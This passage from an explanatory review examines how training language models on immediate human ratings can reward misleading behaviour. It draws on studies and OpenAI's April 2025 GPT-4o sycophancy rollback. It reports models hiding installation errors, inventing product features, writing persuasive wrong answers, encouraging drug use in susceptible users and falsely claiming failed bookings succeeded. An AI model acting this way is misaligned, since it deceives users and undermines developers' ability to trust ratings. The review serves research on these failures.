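Suppose training replaces the truly best policy with a different one that looks best. $J_{\text{obs}}$ rises and $J$ falls, so the left-hand side grows. The right-hand side must grow too, so overestimates rise, underestimates fall, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same observations, and they describe two kinds of failure that can result.

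Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better to the rater than a reference policy does, and the rater overestimates it by more. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive. Suppose an assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the user loses 5 points. If the assistant suppresses the error message, the user loses 6, because hiding the failure adds to the harm. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install the package, in which case the user loses nothing. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the rater expects a loss of 3 points. The hidden failure therefore gets a better rating than the visible one, although it is worse for the user.

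With these numbers, hiding errors earns more reward unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, which used an artificial rater, models trained with standard RLHF learned to hide errors only when the rater's suspicion was below the predicted threshold.

Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which a policy leads the rater to underestimate its work less, but does worse work as a result. Suppose the assistant installs a second package. Success is worth 5 points and failure loses 1. By default, the log records only failures. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, which takes away 1 point. If half of all attempts succeed, the default is worth 2 points on average and the long log 1.5. But if a sceptical rater thinks there is only a 10% chance of success when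 the log doesn't mention the package, the rater values an unlogged success at 0.5 points and a logged one at 4, so training favours the long log.

Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An assistant might spend most of its answer to the job question showing how carefully it has considered everything, and give the user less help in deciding.

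A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about the evidence would not have these problems, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Suppose a chatbot always tells customers that the shop has a suitable television, although only 30% of shops stock one. A customer who knew this would give the claim a 30% chance of being true and keep their money. Lang and colleagues regard such a rater as unrealistic, and training makes the rater's task harder by changing how the policy behaves.

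Developers might instead correct for the rater's limited view. If they knew what a rater would believe after each observation, they could account for those beliefs when inferring what the rater values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and the method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the rater's choices were consistent with more than one account of what the rater wanted. Even the three successes depended on exact knowledge of the simulated rater's beliefs, which developers do not have for people.

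Advice is harder to evaluate than the cases Lang and colleagues model. In their model, the rater's observations depend on what has happened, and the AI cannot add false claims of its own. They deliberately leave out cases such as a system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. In a conversation about a job, the AI's answer is itself a set of claims, some about events that have not happened yet. Even a complete log could not show whether the claims about the future are true when the rater has to choose.

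### What "short-horizon" means

Some of the mathematics behind RLHF assumes that raters think only about the present. Researchers often train robots and game-playing programs by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the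 best possible. When actions have predictable effects, the formula is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

$V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour could earn from that point on. The second $V^*$ counts reward after the clip ends, so it reflects that the first car is about to crash.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination worth $50, and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. They collected 1,812 choices between clips from 50 people who had understood the task. The regret model scored 0.57 on a logarithmic penalty for poor predictions, where lower is better, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These scores are roughly equivalent to assigning probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% to the choices people made. The improvement is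 modest, but it supports the view that people consider what could happen after a clip ends. These players had learned the rules and the value of each event before judging. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true where they lack expertise.

The same idea changes how to interpret RLHF for language models. In the usual interpretation, a rater's choice reveals the reward for one reply, and training sets the discount factor to 0, as if later turns did not matter. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, find this hard to justify for assistants that hold long conversations. If raters choose by regret instead, the score the model learns already includes their judgment of everything that will follow, so choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense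 whatever the discount factor. The training algorithm is the same under both interpretations.

A rating therefore rests on short-horizon evidence, though the rater may care about the long term. A rater might choose answer A because they believe the user will be happier in five years, while knowing nothing about those years except what answer A led them to expect. Asking raters to consider the long term doesn't give them more evidence. The judges who compared AI advice with Reddit replies ranked them by benefit over the next few months, but they learned nothing more about the people who had asked.

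*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that beliefs about what comes next affect people's choices. It gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive well enough to stay on it. In a study, changing human raters' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. With advice, much depends on the user's abilities instead. A plan to negotiate a higher salary before resigning is good for a confident negotiator and risky for someone else, and a paid annotator has to guess which kind of person asked.

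If raters' forecasts are wrong, a learning system might still be able to work out what they want. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that has to reach some treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that leaving the left side of the grid brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A system that knows the layout and assumes that the rater does too will conclude that the rater values the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead model the choice with two separate terms:

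$$\text{score} = \text{reward during the clip} + \hat{V}(\text{end})$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the rater's estimate of what will follow, which may be mistaken. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, fitting both terms recovers the rater's goals even when the forecast is wrong. For example, a chess player may often prefer positions in which the opponent has lost a queen, but only because this helps the player win, so the system should learn to value winning.

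Separating a rater's goals from the rater's mistakes works best when the clips contain some of the rewards that people care about. Career advice contains almost none, because the salary, the colleagues and the risk of redundancy all come later. Nearly all of its score is the rater's forecast, so comparing two such answers gives a learning system very little evidence for distinguishing goals from mistakes.

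## What happens when models are trained on immediate ratings

Liang and colleagues tested whether training on immediate ratings would teach models to tell the persuasive lies that those ratings reward in their online shop. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides the shop, they tested a chatbot that recommended restaurants and another that advised on online courses. In every conversation, the customer had one requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, some of which the chatbot's data could leave unspecified.

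A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both customer and rater. It visited two shops with different chatbots, decided what to buy in each, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. In ordinary RLHF, it chose before learning anything more about its purchases, while in reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first learned whether each product it had bought met the requirement. Each method used 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

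### High ratings and bad purchases

The researchers trained models with both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Evidence behind the ratings | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
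| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

On the original five-point scale, the ratings of 0.97 and 0.41 are about 4.9 and 3.8. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and nothing scores lower, so a true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. A company that compared the two PPO chatbots by their ratings would keep the harmful one.

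As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The gap was wider with PPO than with DPO. This may be because PPO optimizes more strongly for answers that please the rater, but the algorithms also differ in other ways.

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Of the three televisions available, two had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the shop's data didn't list a resolution for the third, which cost $1,010. The model trained with DPO on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K and recommended it. The model trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

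Hindsight training did not remove every incentive to mislead. In another conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the hindsight-trained model described the $950 machine as the only suitable option. The customer bought it and scored 0.81, since a suitable machine was available for 81% of the price. In this version of RLHS, the rater learned only about the product it had bought, so it could not discover the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues warn that this partial hindsight may still encourage a model to conceal prices.

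Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility. The effects carried over, more weakly, to questions unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, a public test of whether a model can recognise made-up statements, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on the shopping task with immediate ratings, and was 58% after training with hindsight. On the hallucination part of another test, TrustLLM, average accuracy barely changed with immediate ratings (44% to 43%) and rose to 50% with hindsight.

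All of this depends on a language model behaving like a customer. To check, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The simulated rater preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in twenty tries. Majority voting also hides how many people disagreed.

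### Two hundred people in the shop

A separate study had 200 people act as customers. Half talked to a Llama-3-8B model that DPO had trained on immediate ratings, and half to one trained with hindsight. The researchers gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and the trained model had written the chatbot's replies in advance. They then bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

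| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers' first ratings of the service were about equal on average for the two chatbots, so the shop could not have detected a problem from those averages. For the hindsight-trained model, a customer's first rating correlated with how good the purchase was. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the model trained on immediate ratings; training on those ratings had made them nearly useless as a sign of quality.

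The participants role-played for about five minutes and spent none of their own money, so someone buying a real television might question the chatbot more closely. The models were also small, even for their time, and current assistants may be less likely to invent a product feature.

The setting matters more than either of these. Only the chatbot could see the table of facts, and the outcome came moments after the purchase, with no luck involved. Whether a television had 8K was already settled before the customer asked, so hindsight in this shop works much like a fact check. The experiments give strong evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to make false claims that a check would expose. They are less informative about the job offer, where the user may follow honest, well-informed advice and still be unlucky.

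### Persuasive wrong answers and a disputed experiment

Raters can also misjudge answers when they have the evidence they need but too little time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to imitate good answers, trained them further with PPO, and asked people to judge the output from before and after PPO.

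Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to reading questions. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and none of the judges knew which version of the model had produced the answer.

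The reading task used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, because the researchers had noticed that students usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
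|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. With the reward model trained on judgments of arguments, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after PPO, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it, so the judges had not become careless.

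Before PPO, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their tests, which the programs tended to pass. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness in a comparison run, it became more accurate, and its mistakes fooled people far less often.

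Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of "a standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and disagreed. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), although the stories averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, they estimated that 86–89% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument without seeing any of the story, only the question and the two possible answers.

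A policy in this position usually cannot work out the right answer and gets no extra reward for finding it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment. The trained model also gave the same letter almost every time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it cannot fully explain the original decline.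 The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, and the experiments did not separate their effects.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and did not repeat the study with human judges. The code for the programming task had a similar fault. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

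In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the reward models' flaws as deliberate, because they wanted to simulate poor supervision and a person with little time cannot check a long article either. They still describe the deception as unintended, since they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned none of this. They also point out that in the earlier research Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

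The critique seems right that this was not an ordinary pipeline, and the reading results are poor evidence of how often normal RLHF makes a model misleading. But the human judgments still show that people with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from a model whose reward could not depend on the truth. For a factual question about a story, a developer can fix that by supplying the missing pages. Advice about the job offer is closer to the broken setup, because the events that would settle the question haven't happened yet and no rater can know them.

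### Training on users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a more direct route to the same problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

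The experiments used four settings. In the first, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and wanted encouragement. In the second, users asked for help deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, users dealt with a booking assistant whose tool always failed, but they couldn't see the failure. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

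Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval, and left out the risks when they were undecided. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of their trips. A user who believes a flight is booked gives a thumbs-up before finding out that it isn't.

These simulated users' instructions led them to reward harm, so it is unsurprising that harmful responses were rated well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that few real people would behave this way in some of the settings. In the setting about harmful first-time decisions, for example, users who followed the bad advice always had a good experience immediately afterwards. The researchers therefore ran a second test in the therapy-like setting, this time with only some users who could be won over by harmful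 encouragement. Short descriptions in the prompt hinted at which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to give everyone else suitable advice. Any consistent difference between the groups was enough for the model to distinguish them, even if nothing mentioned gullibility. The simulation cannot show how many real users are susceptible.

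Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. Those tests were weak detectors anyway, since the harmful model scored no worse than the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. But in the booking setting, it removed conversations in which the assistant falsely claimed that a booking had succeeded and left those in which it discouraged the trip, so the model learned to discourage trips. Asking whether this is really good weather for New York looks harmless without the information that the booking tool has failed.

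### Polite customers

Most users never press a rating button, but they do reply, and a developer might treat a warm reply as a sign of success. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tried this with very small shopping agents built on Qwen3, a family of open models. The main agent, which had 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated shop, and each night Kongsilp fine-tuned it on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Unlike standard RLHF, this method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, but it also depends on an immediate judgment.

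When the agent was trained on the true outcome, its score on separate test purchases rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Kongsilp then replaced the true outcome with the judgments of a second small model, which was given the customer's request and reaction but not the result. The simulated customers' reactions were based on whether they had got what they wanted, and resembled those of real people, with praise, complaints, vague remarks and polite ways of giving up.

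In three of the five runs, the agents stopped buying things after the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. In one case, a customer had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this conversation the top score, and the agent trained on the failed attempt as an example to follow. Each of the three runs had trained on one to three such conversations.

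A few bad examples could do this because the model had little else to learn from on the first night, and because most of the skill was in completing a purchase at all. Three polite customers would not have the same effect on a larger model trained on millions of ratings, but it could still learn the same error more gradually if the error were consistent.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether a reaction contains a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to the agents trained on true outcomes. They then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons had been failures. Kongsilp does not know why they declined. They had only about two lessons a day, but agents in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks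 on fewer.

Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately did not help when the customers were mistaken. In a customer-service simulation, an agent changed bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see, so they often sincerely thanked it after it had broken a rule or missed part of their request. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%.

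Agents trained on true outcomes also got worse in that simulation, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the overall difference between them and the agents trained on customers' reactions was not statistically significant. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the agents trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%. The shop and the customer-service desk need different fixes, because a developer can build a judge that recognises politeness, but no judge can use a customer's thanks to recover a fact the customer didn't know.

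### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew after a few days. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

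Adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal was a reasonable thing to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

The combined model then generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

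The trial could hardly have shown whether the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. If users' ratings had made the model too agreeable, it would tend to score well on a test based largely on users' ratings. Similarly, the customers in Liang and colleagues' shop gave the misleading chatbot good ratings until they found out what they had bought.

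Only OpenAI could observe the training process. The table separates the events it reported from its explanations of them.

| What OpenAI reported as fact | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' thumbs | The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check |
| Each change looked beneficial on its own | Each change may have contributed once combined |
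| Trial users seemed to like the model, and some testers had doubts | Users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards agreement |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI qualified its main causal claims with words such as "early assessment", "we believe" and "likely". Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had written more directly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive as a result. Neither post reports retraining the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would test this explanation. The explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, and OpenAI had far more evidence than it published. But the update it rolled back remains only a plausible case of immediate ratings doing harm, because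 OpenAI made several other changes at the same time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a release. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good, and it planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes affect how the company checks a finished model. For training, OpenAI announced in its first post that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction, or how long it would wait before measuring it.

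### Annotators and users as targets

Most of these experiments, and the GPT-4o update, concern ratings from users, which a policy can exploit in a way that it usually cannot exploit ratings from annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can only learn what works on annotators in general. But a user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the answer.

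A calculation with made-up ratings shows how the result of training can depend on whether a policy can tell raters apart. Suppose that 2% of raters give harmful encouragement a score of 1 and sound advice a score of 0, while the other 98% give sound advice 1 and harmful encouragement −1. A policy that cannot tell the two groups apart averages 0.98 with sound advice and −0.96 with harmful encouragement, so training removes the encouragement. A policy that can tell them apart averages 1.00 by giving each group the answer it rates higher. The gain of 0.02 is too small to stand out in an average over all users, but within the 2% the harmful answer always scores higher.

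Anonymity offers less protection when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, as the crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF did, because their messages reveal something about them. It also doesn't protect against weaknesses that most annotators share. A confident tone and invented statistics work on a wide range of people, so the policy can use both without information about any individual.

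Chandna and colleagues similarly accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues reveals much about standard training on annotators' ratings. The evidence of misleading behaviour is stronger for training on users' feedback, though much of that evidence comes from simulations, and the best real example has more than one possible cause.

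Developers can also improve annotator and user ratings in different ways. They can give annotators sources, more time and a bonus for accuracy. They have little control over how users rate, since users choose when to do it and may give a good rating just to be polite. But developers can ask a user who wanted advice about a job offer to rate that advice again after starting the job. This wouldn't work with annotators, because they were never going to take the job.

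## Why the outcomes of advice are hard to use as labels

Suppose the developer follows up a year after answer A urged a user to take a new job, and the user reports being fairly happy there, at 6 out of 10. The developer would like to train on that 6, but whether it counts for or against answer A depends on how happy the user would have been if answer B had kept them in the old job. Answer A did well if the user would now be at a 4 in the old job, and badly if they would be at an 8.

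### The outcome nobody sees

The effect of advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under other advice. Statisticians write it in terms of potential outcomes, which are the outcomes that one person would have under each option. For user $i$,

$$\text{effect}_i = Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)$$

where $Y_i(A)$ is how things turn out after answer A and $Y_i(B)$ is how they turn out after answer B. The user acts on one answer, so one of the two terms is always missing. Asking the user doesn't supply it, because someone who has left a job can only guess what another year there would have been like.

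Developers can compare two policies by choosing at random which one advises each user. The two groups of users then start out alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect of using one policy instead of the other. This estimate shows which policy is better overall, but it doesn't provide a label for the advice any one person received, and reward models normally learn from such labels.

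### One resignation

A user who asks whether to resign may ignore the advice, or may have meant to resign anyway. Suppose 40% of users who get answer A resign, compared with 30% of those who get answer B. Getting answer A instead of B therefore changes the decision of about one user in ten. If resigning improves those users' lives by half a standard deviation, and the answers affect users' lives only through this decision, the average difference between the groups is just 0.05 standard deviations.

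Outcomes are still hard to interpret if we look only at users who took the advice, because their reasons for taking it may also affect how they fare. This problem is known as confounding. Suppose that half of all users have savings, and that 60% of them resign, compared with 20% of the rest. A year later, people with savings average 7 out of 10 for happiness and people without average 5, whether or not they resigned. Three-quarters of those who resigned have savings, so they average 6.5, while those who stayed average about 5.7. Resigning appears to have helped, although it had no effect on happiness. Comparing participants who did and did not follow the advice in a UK trial cited by Anderson and colleagues would have the same problem, since they chose whether to follow it.

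Adjusting for known differences helps only if the developer has recorded the ones that matter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly varied how many adverts people heard. When researchers tried to estimate the long-term effects without using the randomisation, their results were often biased even after elaborate adjustments, and sometimes had the direction of the effect wrong.

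Luck and other influences also affect the outcome. The new company may lose its biggest customer, or the user may have a baby and find any job exhausting. Such events roughly balance out in large random groups, but for one user they can easily matter more than the advice did.

Many users will never report back, and Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups can be sparse and biased. If 60% of users are happy with how things went, and half of the happy users reply but only a fifth of the unhappy ones do, 79% of replies will be happy. Choosing policies at random doesn't remove this bias, because people decide whether to reply after the advice has had its effect. For example, if an answer ruins a few users and they abandon the service, its survey results will look better because those users are missing from them.

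When a user reports the outcome of advice a year after receiving it, the developer has probably replaced the model that gave it. The developer could still train on the report, but the new model may make different mistakes. Platforms typically run experiments for between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A longer trial doesn't avoid the problem if the developer keeps updating the model during it, because the result then reflects a series of models.

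### Good advice that turns out badly

Asking users to judge the advice, rather than to report how their lives are going, introduces another error. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, even when they know the outcome was due to chance.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

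The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. A later experiment used simple gambles so that participants wouldn't suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated a man's choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

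In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

Hindsight ratings can also mislead. Users will probably rate sound advice lower if it led them to join a company that then failed, and reckless advice higher if it happened to work out.

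Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reason for suspicion when the decision maker may have known something the judge does not. In Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight, the chatbot had the product data, so when a television turned out to lack 8K, the outcome showed that the chatbot had made a false claim. Outcomes also help people learn the odds in similar cases. A long run of failures among the companies an assistant recommends would be much stronger evidence about its advice than a single failure.

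Even a long run can mislead if raters record only which option turned out better. Suppose that resigning leaves nine users in ten better off by 1 point and costs the tenth 15 points, while staying scores 0. The average value of resigning is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-15) = -0.6$$

If raters see how both options turned out and pick the better one, 90% will prefer resigning, and a Bradley-Terry reward model will score it about 2.2 points higher. Each rater judges their own case correctly, but the comparisons don't record the size of the one large loss. Averaging each option's outcome scores before comparing the options would avoid this if the developer has enough outcomes.

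### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two policies to find out which gives better advice. A common standard for such trials is 80% power at 5% significance, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

Measure outcomes in standard deviations, and let $d$ be the true difference between the policies. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$. To meet both requirements, $d$ has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors, which gives

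$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that a user picked at random from the better policy's group has a better outcome than a user picked at random from the other group, assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve.

| Effect, $d$ | People per group | Chance that one pair of outcomes favours the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
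| 0.2 | 392 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 51% |

Detecting the effect of 0.05 from the resignation example takes about 12,560 users in total. If only one in five replies a year later, the developer has to enrol about 62,800, and the replies may still be biased. The study would compare only two policies, and both may be obsolete by the time it ends.

Raters can compare two answers within minutes of the model writing them. OpenAI collected such rankings for about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and each ranking gives information about particular answers. A developer could also compare individual outcomes in pairs, but with an effect size of 0.2, the better policy produces the better outcome in only 56% of pairs. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Raters can share a mistake, but their agreement still gives the model a much more consistent pattern to learn. Anderson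 and colleagues argue that optimisation tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful.

### Which reply gets the credit

The user with the job offer may receive twenty replies from the assistant before deciding. If the move goes badly, the developer has one result and twenty replies that might have contributed to it. Working out which earlier actions led to a later result is called credit assignment.

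*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy problem named after the morning decision to carry an umbrella, which matters only if it rains in the afternoon. An agent takes 50 steps, but only its first action has any consequence. At the end, it gains 0.02 points if that action was right and loses 0.02 if it was wrong. At every earlier step, it randomly gains 0.12 or loses 0.08.

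The random rewards give the total a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the right first action adds only 0.04 compared with the wrong one, an effect of 0.057 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting this effect reliably from totals alone would take about 4,800 episodes with each first action.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms give more credit to actions that come shortly before a result. In the job conversation, a closing remark about notice periods could get more credit or blame than an early claim that the company was thriving. Hindsight credit assignment instead trains a model to estimate, from the result, which action probably came before it. Suppose the policy recommends resigning in half of similar conversations, but in 70% of those that end in regret. The method then weights the regret by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ when it scores that recommendation, and by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$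 when it scores the advice to stay.

Ramesh and colleagues found that their version of this method helped when a long, noisy stretch separated an action from its result. Standard methods were preferable when useful feedback came soon after the action. The hindsight estimates also depend on how the current policy behaves, so researchers typically train them only on the latest data. With career advice, even the latest outcomes would come from a policy at least a year old.

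Some effects of advice build up over several conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but over several weeks such replies can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. No single reply is much to blame. Comparing whole conversation histories avoids dividing the blame among replies, but someone still has to record how each one ended. The developer's record may also be incomplete, since the user can also talk to friends or to another company's assistant.

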